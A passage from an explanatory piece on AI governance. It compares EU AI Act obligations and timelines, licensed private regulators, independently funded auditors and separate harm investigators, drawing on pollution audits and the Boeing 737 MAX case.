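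General-purpose models don't need approval either. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to such a model, fine its developer or order the model withdrawn. The developer can challenge the decision in court.

| What the law covers | Duties before sale | Duties after sale | When they apply |
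|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | The company may not sell the product | None, as sale is illegal | Since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation; risk tests for the most powerful models | Continued risk management and incident reports for the most powerful models | Since August 2025 for new models, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and marking | Usually the company's own assessment | Monitoring and incident reports | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
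| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Often a check by an outside body | Monitoring and incident reports | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025 because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. Making rules in advance is useful because a developer can read what the Commission may demand and on what grounds, which Anthropic could not do on 12 June. But it is also difficult. The original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. As of December 2026, the Act's assessment rules still don't require anyone to assess an AI tutor before a school buys it.

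### Private regulators

Governments could also leave the technical work to licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wants and license several regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check products.

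An education ministry might require that, after two years, pupils who use an AI tutor write as well as similar pupils who don't. One private regulator might test pupils every month, while another might examine how the tutor responds when asked for a finished essay. The ministry would check pupils' writing itself and revoke a regulator's licence if pupils using the tutors it oversaw fell behind.

That last step is essential, because developers would otherwise choose the most lenient regulator. It works only if the government can observe the results. Suppose a lax regulator leaves its clients with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, ten times the chance under a strict one. The lax regulator still has a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge private regulators some other way, such as by planting faults in models and seeing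 which ones find them.

Competition among private regulators also requires enough customers. A regulator that earns most of its income from one of six frontier developers would risk losing that income if it failed the developer's model. A government that lacks the expertise to test AI models may also struggle to judge the people who test them.

### Outside auditors

The White House accord relies on auditors, who have a narrower task than private regulators. They assess whether a company's controls work as intended. Because the company largely chooses those controls, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its own weak rules.

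Who pays the auditor matters too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories began to pollute less.

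AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund for auditors assigned by a public body. Evaluating a model is harder than measuring smoke, so auditors would also need common standards, access to models and internal records, and the right to publish their main findings. Even then, someone must be able to delay a release if the model does badly in an audit, and under the accord that decision stays with the company.

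### Independent measurement of harm

Someone also has to find out what happens once people use a product. American aviation separates this job from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the safety rules. Because the board makes no rules itself, it can criticise the FAA. An AI regulator that had approved a model would likewise be a poor judge of whether the model had done harm.

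An investigator of AI harms would need compulsory incident reports and figures on how many people use each product. If one chatbot has 300 reported incidents among 100 million users and another has 60 among 5 million, the second has four times as many per user. The investigator would also need surveys, like the one that revealed Facebook's effect on students, to detect slow effects such as those on jobs or writing. Companies hold much of this data and have little reason to share it voluntarily.

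Measuring a risk doesn't help if the regulator fails to act on the result. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA grounded them three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many other countries had already done so.
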